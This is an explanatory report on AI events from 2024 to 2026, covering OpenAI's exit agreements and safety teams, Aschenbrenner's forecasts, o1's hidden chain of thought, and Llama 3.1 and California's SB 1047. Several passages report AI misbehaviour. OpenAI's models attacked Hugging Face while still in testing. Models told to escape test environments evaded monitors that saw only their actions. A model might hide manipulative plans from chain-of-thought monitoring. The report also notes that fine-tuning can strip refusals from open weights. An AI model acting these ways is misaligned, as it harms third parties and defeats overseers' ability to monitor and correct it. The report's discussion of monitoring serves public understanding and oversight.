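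OpenAI withdrew the terms before any court ruled on them. Whether they were enforceable probably made little difference to most departing employees. Someone with seven days to decide, a large part of their family's wealth at stake and no lawyer will tend to sign even a contract that might not hold up in court. OpenAI could also exclude a former employee from a tender offer without a court order.

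In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged employees from reporting concerns to regulators. Federal rules forbid companies from obstructing reports of possible securities violations to the agency, and a company can break those rules by making a threat it never carries out. The complaint therefore depends more on what the agreements led employees to believe than on whether OpenAI could have won in court.

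### Reading the silence

Many people online had been asking "What did Ilya see?" since November 2023. They assumed Sutskever had discovered something frightening at OpenAI, and his months of silence seemed to add to the mystery. Fortune recalled that when Altman was fired, Reuters had linked the firing to a secret project on AI reasoning.

The exit agreements greatly weaken that argument. Silence is evidence of a secret only if people who have one are more likely to keep quiet than people who don't. Suppose that nine in ten leavers who knew something alarming would have signed and kept quiet, and that nearly all of the others would have done the same. An outsider who hears nothing should then become very slightly less worried, so the silence of OpenAI's former staff was almost no evidence either way.

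The post on canaries applied the idea of the warrant canary to former OpenAI employees. A warrant canary is a public notice that an organisation has received no secret government order, which the organisation takes down if one arrives. Former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI could say so publicly, and readers could then draw conclusions about those who did not. Few had confirmed their release at first, and the post suggested that OpenAI had not written to everyone. The release also excluded people with two-sided agreements. Sutskever reportedly had one, so his continued silence is no easier to interpret than before.

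The release from the ban on criticism in May allowed a rough test. If the ban had been hiding a terrible discovery, some account of it might have come out afterwards. More people did speak. Gizmodo covered the concerns of Gretchen Krueger, who had also quit and warned readers not to dismiss them as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected". In June eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them mainly for offering so few details.

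The public complaints were about priorities and accountability, and nobody described a hidden AI system. This is only weak evidence against the more dramatic theories about Sutskever, because OpenAI had given up its right to punish criticism but kept its right to protect confidential information. A former employee could now say that the company was careless but might still be unable to give the example that would persuade a sceptic. Helen Toner, who voted with Sutskever to remove Altman, has attributed the firing to what she called a pattern of dishonesty on Altman's part, an explanation that doesn't require a frightening discovery.

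### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI kept reorganizing its safety work. In September 2024 it created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. The next month it disbanded the group that advised on its readiness for AGI, when the group's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. By early 2026 it had disbanded the mission alignment team too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and its head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Achiam has since left the company.

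The most serious report concerns the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Both OpenAI and the newspaper describe an arrangement in which senior researchers are each responsible for one kind of danger, such as biological weapons or hacking. They disagree largely over whether that still amounts to a team.

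The engineering manager on Hacker News had recommended this arrangement two years earlier, and TNW gave much the same reason for it: warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them, while specialists who work alongside the builders can influence what they build. However, no single group would now see all the risks together.

The events of summer 2026 do not clearly support either side. The Preparedness team still existed while OpenAI's models were attacking Hugging Face, which went on for months, so having a dedicated team did not prevent the worst failure. But OpenAI also showed restraint after the team was reportedly broken up, or at least changed. In early August it slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. OpenAI has not said who made that decision. It did tell TNW that the specialists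 all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, whose role in overseeing this work it had not previously made public.

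## Situational Awareness and o1: was advanced AI close?

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on its Superalignment team, in the spring of 2024. The reason was that he had allegedly leaked information, according to a report by The Information that jeffreycaruso quoted on LessWrong. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent a brainstorming document on safety to a few outside researchers for comment. On 4 June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page forecast in which AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had been on the same team, called it "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read" (Aaronson, in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*). Three months later OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, which renewed the debate between believers and sceptics.

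We found no stored copy of a Hacker News thread on "Situational Awareness", and only one short exchange about o1 from 2024. The arguments below therefore come partly from other readers at the time and partly from later Hacker News threads where users discussed the same questions.

### The arithmetic

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so half an order of magnitude is roughly a tripling. The computation that companies used to train their best models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, mainly because they were spending more. Researchers were also finding better algorithms, which cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about the same factor each year. A better algorithm has the same effect as a bigger computer, so he multiplies the two gains and calls the product effective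 compute. Over four years that gives

10^(0.5 × 4) × 10^(0.5 × 4) = 100 × 100 = 10,000

Aschenbrenner forecast another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which he likened to a preschooler growing into a smart high-school student. He estimated that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2 and that algorithms improved 10- to 100-fold in between, for a combined gain of 30,000- to 1,000,000-fold. His headline figure for the next jump, about 100,000-fold, falls in that range, but the trends in computing power and algorithms alone don't reach it. Either computing power would have to grow 1,000-fold by the end of 2027, which he called plausible, or algorithms would have to improve more than his best guess. He thought 100-fold growth in computing power was very likely by then.

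He also counted on a third kind of progress, which he called "unhobbling." This meant letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or having it work through a problem in steps. He expected this to turn chatbots into something like remote workers. Unhobbling is the hardest of the three to measure, and he left it out of his graph of effective compute.

From all this he concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of copies could then do AI research, and might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. If so, whoever stole the algorithms would save themselves years of work, and Aschenbrenner complained that American labs were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". (Mark Zuckerberg would argue in July that weights will be stolen anyway.)

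### Trusting the trend lines

The best argument for taking the lines seriously was that people who dismissed them had underestimated progress. When researchers released MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5%. Professional forecasters expected slow progress, but a model reached 50% within about a year, and by 2024 the best scores were above 90%. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his exams before 2029, but GPT-4 got one two months later.

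Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that Aschenbrenner's case rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner himself had raised one of the most serious problems, that training data could run out. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public copy of the web contains about 30 trillion without duplicates. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point. Aschenbrenner wrote that without a new method "we'd plateau".

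Another objection concerned hardware. In April 2025 Hacker News users discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In the replies to mchusma, a user called Aurornis complained that *AI 2027* presented a desired curve and ignored the limits on making chips and scaling up training. Another user linked to its separate forecast of computing power, so *AI 2027* had not ignored those limits, though it may have underestimated them.

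A harder objection is that Aschenbrenner had data for effective compute but placed the preschooler and the high-school student on the graph by judgement. GPT-4 beat most students in exams but still failed at things that students find easy. Even if the trend in effective compute continued perfectly, the next model might match a researcher or might only be much better at exams.

Every exponential trend flattens eventually, but that fact is little help in predicting when. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) gives the example of the United Nations' birth rate forecasts, which kept predicting that the decline in some countries was about to level off while it continued. This is a good reply to people who were sure that AI progress was about to stop, but it doesn't help anyone predict when AGI will arrive.

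Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. He had started an investment firm with backing from, among others, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and had said in an interview, "There's a lot of money to be made." By October 2025 his hedge fund managed more than $1.5 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. People who bet early on AGI make money when others come to expect it too, so he had a reason to persuade others. He would also lose money if he was badly wrong. The conflict of interest is a reason to check his numbers, and anyone could check most of them because they came from public estimates. The fund's growth isn't evidence for AGI by 2027, since AI shares can rise without it.

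### What OpenAI released in September

Aschenbrenner had suggested a way around the shortage of training text. A language model in training skims a mathematics textbook once, he wrote, while a student reads a page, tries the problems, fails and tries again. Training models more like the way students study might let them learn far more from the same book.

OpenAI did something similar with o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, to improve o1's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. The model learned to break problems into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach. Its accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to work on each question.

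| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a hard high-school mathematics exam, one attempt per problem | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions, one attempt per question | 51% | 73% | 77% |

The headlines were about o1, but the public got o1-preview, which was much weaker at mathematics and programming. People who tried o1-preview that week and found it less impressive than the announcement suggested may have judged it accurately.

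### Reasoning or imitation

On Hacker News, a-dub asked whether o1 was just chain of thought, a technique already a few years old, "baked into" the training. Another user, ttul, pasted in an answer from an AI search engine. A third user objected that it "answers nothing the commenter asked". ttul then said that o1 could correct its own errors and examine a problem in more depth when necessary, which ordinary models did badly. a-dub's description of the method was fairly accurate, and ttul's account of what it achieved did not really contradict it.

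The mathematician Terence Tao gave a more careful assessment, which Willison (2024) reproduced on 15 September. Tao found that o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution with plenty of hints, but that it did not come up with the key ideas and made some real mistakes. He compared using it to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and said earlier models had been closer to an incompetent one.

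Sceptics later had a more technical argument. *Does RL Incentivize Reasoning in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, a 2025 paper that leodriesch posted to Hacker News, suggested that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find on the first try answers that the original model would have found after many tries. Another commenter, yorwba, noticed that one of the paper's examples of valid reasoning reached the right number only because two errors cancelled out, so even researchers who read the chains of thought by hand could mistake luck for reasoning.

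The dispute was still going in early 2026. In a small thread, boroboro4 argued that solving problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad proved that models could reason. Ianjit called that success misleading. This was a fair objection at the time, because Olympiad problems do have known solutions and familiar tricks.

That argument is much harder to make now. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Those problems also have known answers, but AI models have helped resolve open problems too. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, The Decoder reported that month. By July a counterexample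 found with Anthropic's model Fable had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, judged that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

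In 2024, the claim that models imitate reasoning mattered mostly because it implied a limit on what they could do. Models have since passed that limit in mathematics by writing new proofs, which they couldn't have copied. One can still say that a model imitates reasoning, if "imitates" refers to what happens inside it or to whether it understands anything.

### The hidden chain of thought

OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's reasoning but hid the reasoning itself. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison picked out safety and competition as two reasons in the company's explanation.

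OpenAI wanted to monitor o1's chain of thought for safety, because a model that is planning to manipulate somebody may reveal the plan there. But if OpenAI trained the model to keep its reasoning polite, the model might learn to omit the plan and still follow it. OpenAI therefore wanted to leave the reasoning untouched, and didn't want to show users the unpolished result.

This is a good reason not to train on the reasoning but a much weaker reason to hide it. OpenAI could have shown users the raw text, with a warning, and ignored their complaints when it trained the next model. Secrecy stops competitors from training their own models on the text, and OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among the factors it weighed. It also enforced the secrecy by warning users who pressed the model on how it thought, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About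 Its Reasoning* ("Strawberry" was o1's code name). The commercial worry was realistic. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed its chain of thought, along with smaller models trained on R1's output.

The case for monitoring depended on the chain of thought being "faithful and legible", a condition OpenAI stated openly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that this is becoming less safe to assume. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also found that recent models told to escape weak test environments more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions, and that no other method can yet fully replace reading the reasoning. So OpenAI was right in 2024 that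 the text was worth protecting, but by hiding it the company also kept most outsiders from checking whether it was still informative.

### Has the forecast held up?

Aschenbrenner seems to have been about right on the growth in effective compute but too confident about where it would come from. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. That is at most about 12 times GPT-4's training computation, on the lowest estimate Aschenbrenner used, and he expected a factor of 100 by the end of 2027. Better algorithms seem to have made up the difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, which would be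 roughly 1,300-fold over four years, where he expected 100-fold. Multiplying the gains from computation and algorithms gives somewhere near 10,000, about the total he expected. This is a rough calculation, and other companies may have trained much larger models.

Automated research has begun, though only for fairly short tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October without help, up from 23% in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Researchers presumably give agents the tasks they think agents can manage, so the rates would probably be lower on a random sample of research work. The estimate also leaves out deciding what to study, which takes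 longer than four hours. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline.

People who follow AI closely still disagree by decades about its timeline. In July 2025 mooreds (2025) started a Hacker News thread, *I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, which drew 442 comments on an essay by Patel. The commenter Animats picked out the essay's main point, that language models don't learn on the job as people do. In November 2026 Patel changed his mind, largely because of the advances in mathematics, and now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of image recognition behind one of Aschenbrenner's trend lines, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) polled for *Experts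 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a later date still. The median expert expected AI to outdo top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it does so this century. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results, and its milestone is far broader than doing an AI researcher's job.

### Which predictions can be judged

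Aschenbrenner's clearest correct prediction was about GPQA. In June 2024 the best model he cited scored about 60%, against about 80% for people with doctorates in the relevant science, and he expected models to master the test within a generation or two. OpenAI reported in September that o1 had outscored the experts the company recruited for comparison. He has also been right so far that a shortage of training text would not stop progress.

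Aschenbrenner's claim about college graduates is less useful. In the June 2024 PDF, he predicted that AI would "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. The version on the essay's website has "many college graduates", which is a far easier target. Neither version specifies the tasks on which AI would outpace them.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done worse than his technical ones, though some of their deadlines are still ahead. Dubach checked the forecasts in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found most of those on technology and infrastructure correct or on course. Most of the political steps had not happened. The leading labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened export controls. Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, so he could still be right about that.

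The sceptics made fewer claims that can be checked. Those who doubted AGI by 2027 will know at the end of that year whether they were right, if they and Aschenbrenner can agree on what counts as AGI. Unlike Caplan, who named an exam and a date, most of those who said that o1 only imitated reasoning didn't name a problem that imitation could never solve.

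## Open weights and SB 1047: should the most capable models be regulated?

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of language models that anyone could download and run. The largest had 405 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A commenter on Hacker News posted its test scores beside those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they were close. Llama scored 88.6 to GPT-4o's 88.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 73.8 to 76.6 on competition mathematics. Other users priced the hardware needed to run it, and one estimated about $10,000 for a home machine with ten second-hand graphics cards that had 240 gigabytes of memory between them. The plan was to compress the model to about five bits per parameter, or 253 gigabytes in total, so the builder would have had to compress it a little more. Even so, a private individual could now run a model close to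 the best public AI at home for roughly that price.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the release in a letter that had its own thread, "Open source AI is the path forward". He compared Llama to Linux, a free operating system that began behind the closed versions of Unix and overtook them because so many people worked on it. He argued that companies that built on open weights could keep their data to themselves and would not depend on a supplier that might change its prices or rules. He also thought open models would be safer because outsiders could examine them, and he expected hostile governments to steal closed models anyway, as Aschenbrenner had feared.

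The comparison with Linux is weakest on safety. When Linux has a security flaw, the maintainers fix it and users install the fix. If a published model turns out to help with cyberattacks, Meta can release a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people already have, and an attacker has no reason to update. Theft is also a narrower danger than publication, since a spy agency that steals a model will probably keep it to itself. One commenter suggested that developers of riskier models hold back the weights for a while to learn what the models might do in the world. Another thought bad actors would get or build such models regardless, but didn't believe Zuckerberg's further claim that institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check, and asked what more computing power would do about deepfakes.

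### Was Llama open source?

Many replies ignored safety and objected to calling Llama "open source". Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and Meta did not release the training data. One commenter argued that the source of a language model is the text it learned from, so Llama was only "open weight". Another, who fine-tuned models for a living (trained existing models further on new examples), disagreed. This commenter said that people who share a software library don't have to share the tools they wrote it with, and that it was enough that others could modify the result. Another user compared the dispute to a fast-food chain selling a beef burger as vegan and then telling vegans to update their definition.

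In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, published a definition of open source AI. It requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and Llama 3.1 doesn't meet the definition. This hardly matters to most users, who couldn't afford to retrain the model, but it matters more for Zuckerberg's safety argument, because outsiders can't check what the model was trained on.

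Users also asked why Meta would give away such an expensive model. The popular answer was that Meta was following an old business strategy: make the things people buy alongside your product as cheap as possible. Meta sells advertising next to content, so it gains if the tools for making content cost nothing and loses if OpenAI can charge what it likes for them. Meta also had no cloud business to sell the model through. One commenter asked whether this was price dumping. Another replied that pricing below cost to hurt rivals is often illegal, but an extra copy of software costs nothing to make.

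A startup can use a free model whatever Meta's motives are, but those motives affect whether the next model will be free too. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", roughly what his critics had been telling him a year earlier.

### What SB 1047 required

One commenter on Zuckerberg's letter mentioned "the spectre of SB-1047". State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill in early 2024, and it applied only to "covered models". Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces the definition. Until the end of 2026, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations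 and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the $100 million threshold.

The bill dealt with "critical harm", and a commenter pasted its definition into the thread on the veto. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered damage on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

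The final text of California's *SB 1047* required developers to write a safety plan before training began, show the state's Attorney General an unredacted copy, and keep it for five years after they stopped offering the model. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, they could not release it or use it for anything except training and testing. They also had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

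Developers would also have had to be able to shut their models down. Opponents called this a kill switch and warned that nobody could build one for a model that thousands of people had downloaded. But the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explained that the requirement covered only models the developer controlled. Meta, for example, would have had to be able to switch off Llama in its own data centres, but not on other people's computers.

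If a developer broke these rules and somebody was hurt, the Attorney General could sue for damages and a fine. The bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million.

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, most heavily in August.

| | Earlier versions | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | 10^26 operations, or similar performance | 10^26 operations and $100 million |
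| Fine-tuned versions | Original developer responsible, however much others changed the model | Responsibility passes to anyone who fine-tunes above both limits |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
| False safety statements | Perjury | No perjury clause |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A board inside an existing agency |
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Mostly only after harm or an imminent threat |

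The $100 million test and the limit on operations for fine-tuned versions came before August. Wiener added the $10 million limit for fine-tuning in August, and the other changes in the table also date from that month. According to Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, which was critical of the bill, Wiener took many of the August amendments from a letter by Anthropic. Zvi pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the ordinary common law standard, which doesn't require anyone to prove that a product is safe or to prevent every harm. A commenter on the veto still thought that courts could argue endlessly about words like "reasonable". That is true, but they already do so in ordinary lawsuits over faulty products.

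### A startup fine-tunes Llama

Suppose a startup had wanted to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens of legal documents. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and Meta had used about 15 trillion tokens. So Meta's own training took about

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

which is about a third of 10^26. Llama 3.1 was not a covered model, whatever it had cost. Neither Meta nor the startup would have owed the state anything.

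If Meta's next model had been the same size but had met both tests, and the startup had fine-tuned that one instead, the fine-tuning would have taken about 2.4 × 10^20 operations by the same rule, or about 1/120,000 of the limit. The startup would still have had no obligations, and Meta would have remained responsible for the model. The startup would have become responsible only if its fine-tuning had used nearly as much computation as Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

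This was good for the startup but awkward for Meta. A company that keeps its weights private can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, watch who uses it and close accounts. Once the weights are public, a user can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. The spring version of the bill counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after fine-tuning, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final standard was looser, but a careful developer would still have had to consider what the model could do with its safeguards removed. If it could then help somebody build a biological weapon, a closed release might have been lawful, but an open one probably would not have been.

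### Would the bill have ended open releases?

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the Hacker News thread about the veto, one user called it "basically a torpedo against open models". Another believed it would have made open weights illegal above a certain size. Somebody answered that this was nowhere in the bill. In a more careful reply, a user cited the definition of a "safety incident", which included the theft, escape or inadvertent release of a model's weights, and asked how anyone could prevent unauthorised use of weights that were already public. But that definition determined what a developer had to report, and did not forbid anyone from publishing a model on purpose.

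Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* listed the claim that the bill would literally ban open weights among the dumb objections. The better objection was that developers might stop publishing weights because they could not predict their liability. After the bill passed, Mozilla (2024), the maker of Firefox, warned of serious harm to open source. Most open projects were far too small for the bill to cover, so any harm to them would have come through companies like Meta, whose free models they built on.

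The most quoted critic in the thread was Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who teaches a popular free course on deep learning, the technique behind language models. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) objected that the definition of a covered model was so broad that it might include many low-risk open models. A user in the veto thread asked who was making all these open models that cost more than $100 million, and nobody named one.

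The question was reasonable for the bill that Newsom vetoed, but it was unfair to Howard, who had written five months earlier. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* describes the version of that time, which covered any model trained with 10^26 operations and any model that performed as well as one trained with that many operations in 2024. It mentions no $100 million test. As algorithms improve, smaller and cheaper models reach that level, so the bill would have covered more and more of them. Howard was right about that version, and the later cost test largely addressed his objection.

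Another user compared the limits to a law banning computers with more than 640 kilobytes of memory. But the bill covered only models that exceeded both the computing limit and the cost limit, so cheaper computing would have exempted developers. According to figures posted in the Llama thread, each of Meta's chips performed about 400 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If the price of a chip-hour had dropped below about $1.44, training a model with that many operations would have cost less than $100 million and the bill would not have applied.

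### Who stood to gain

Several commenters called the bill regulatory capture, meaning that established companies had used the law to shut out competitors. One described it as a company outlawing whoever gives its product away for free. But most of the established companies opposed the bill, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, while Anthropic gave it cautious support. Elon Musk also supported it. One user said this was because his AI company was losing to the leaders and to Llama. Another asked why, in that case, Musk would worry about Llama more than Altman did.

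Big companies' opposition to SB 1047 doesn't prove that it wouldn't have protected them from competition. One commenter recalled that Facebook and Google had opposed the European Union's privacy law even though it increased their market share, perhaps because it also shrank the market. But a law can protect incumbents only from companies it burdens, and SB 1047 exempted everyone who spent less than $100 million on a model. It could therefore have held back only very rich competitors, above all Meta.

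The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google barely mentioned SB 1047's whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers. OpenAI told The Markup that its own policy protected employees' right to raise concerns with any government agency. Three months earlier, the company was still telling departing staff to sign away their right to criticise it.

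Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, also lobbied against the bill, which the Senate had passed 32 to 1 in May (Fortune, 2024). In June, Y Combinator and a group of AI startups wrote to the chairs of two Assembly committees that the bill could "undermine competition". According to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), the companies also argued that developers could go to jail if somebody misused their software, because they had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a founder who had honestly described a safety plan would not have committed it if a customer misused the software. Wiener complained to Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* counted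 the perjury claim among four significant falsehoods about the bill, but Wiener still removed the perjury clause in August.

On Hacker News, the June thread about Y Combinator's letter got 8 comments, while the April thread about Howard's objection got 190. Many submissions get little attention for ordinary reasons, so the low count is not evidence that anyone protected Y Combinator. Stored copies of these earlier threads could not be found, so this report has only their titles and comment counts, which a user listed in the veto thread.

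### Size or use

Newsom's reason for vetoing the bill differed from those of most people who applauded the veto. He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

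Many commenters agreed that the law should regulate use. One said that a model a hundred times larger than any existing one would be harmless if nobody read its output, while a small, stupid one could do great damage in a hospital. Another replied that people do read the output of every model and can act on it. A third thought that rules for each use would be far more intrusive than SB 1047, and that Newsom was not being honest. This user said Newsom would have been more likely to veto the bill if it had covered more models.

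Newsom later signed a law based on size that required much less of the companies, which supports that suspicion. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It requires developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement or liability for critical harm, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. A draft also included outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but lawmakers removed them.

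Later models have nevertheless supported his criticism of the threshold. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 1047 would not have covered them, and no agency could have lowered the threshold until 2027. The performance test that Howard disliked would probably have covered them, but it would also have covered many cheap open models, and someone would have had to estimate how well a hypothetical model from 2024 would have performed.

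Rules about use have not clearly done better. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in 2026 while OpenAI was still testing them, before anyone had used them in a hospital or a bank. A law about high-risk uses would not have covered that. SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down before training began, so those duties would have applied if the models were large enough.

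### Open weights since the veto

The United States fell behind in open models despite the veto. The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the leading closed ones. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

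One commenter in the veto thread doubted that California had any leverage over AI, since the algorithms were public and the chips came from abroad. This was a good point about open weights. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost less than $6 million, far below SB 1047's cost threshold. If fear of the bill had stopped Meta from publishing its largest models, developers could have switched to Chinese models that the bill did not cover.

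Members of Congress have since proposed stricter laws than the one Newsom vetoed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which SB 1047 did not require. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws. A regulator with these powers could stop an American company from publishing a model's weights but could do little about a Chinese model that people had already downloaded.
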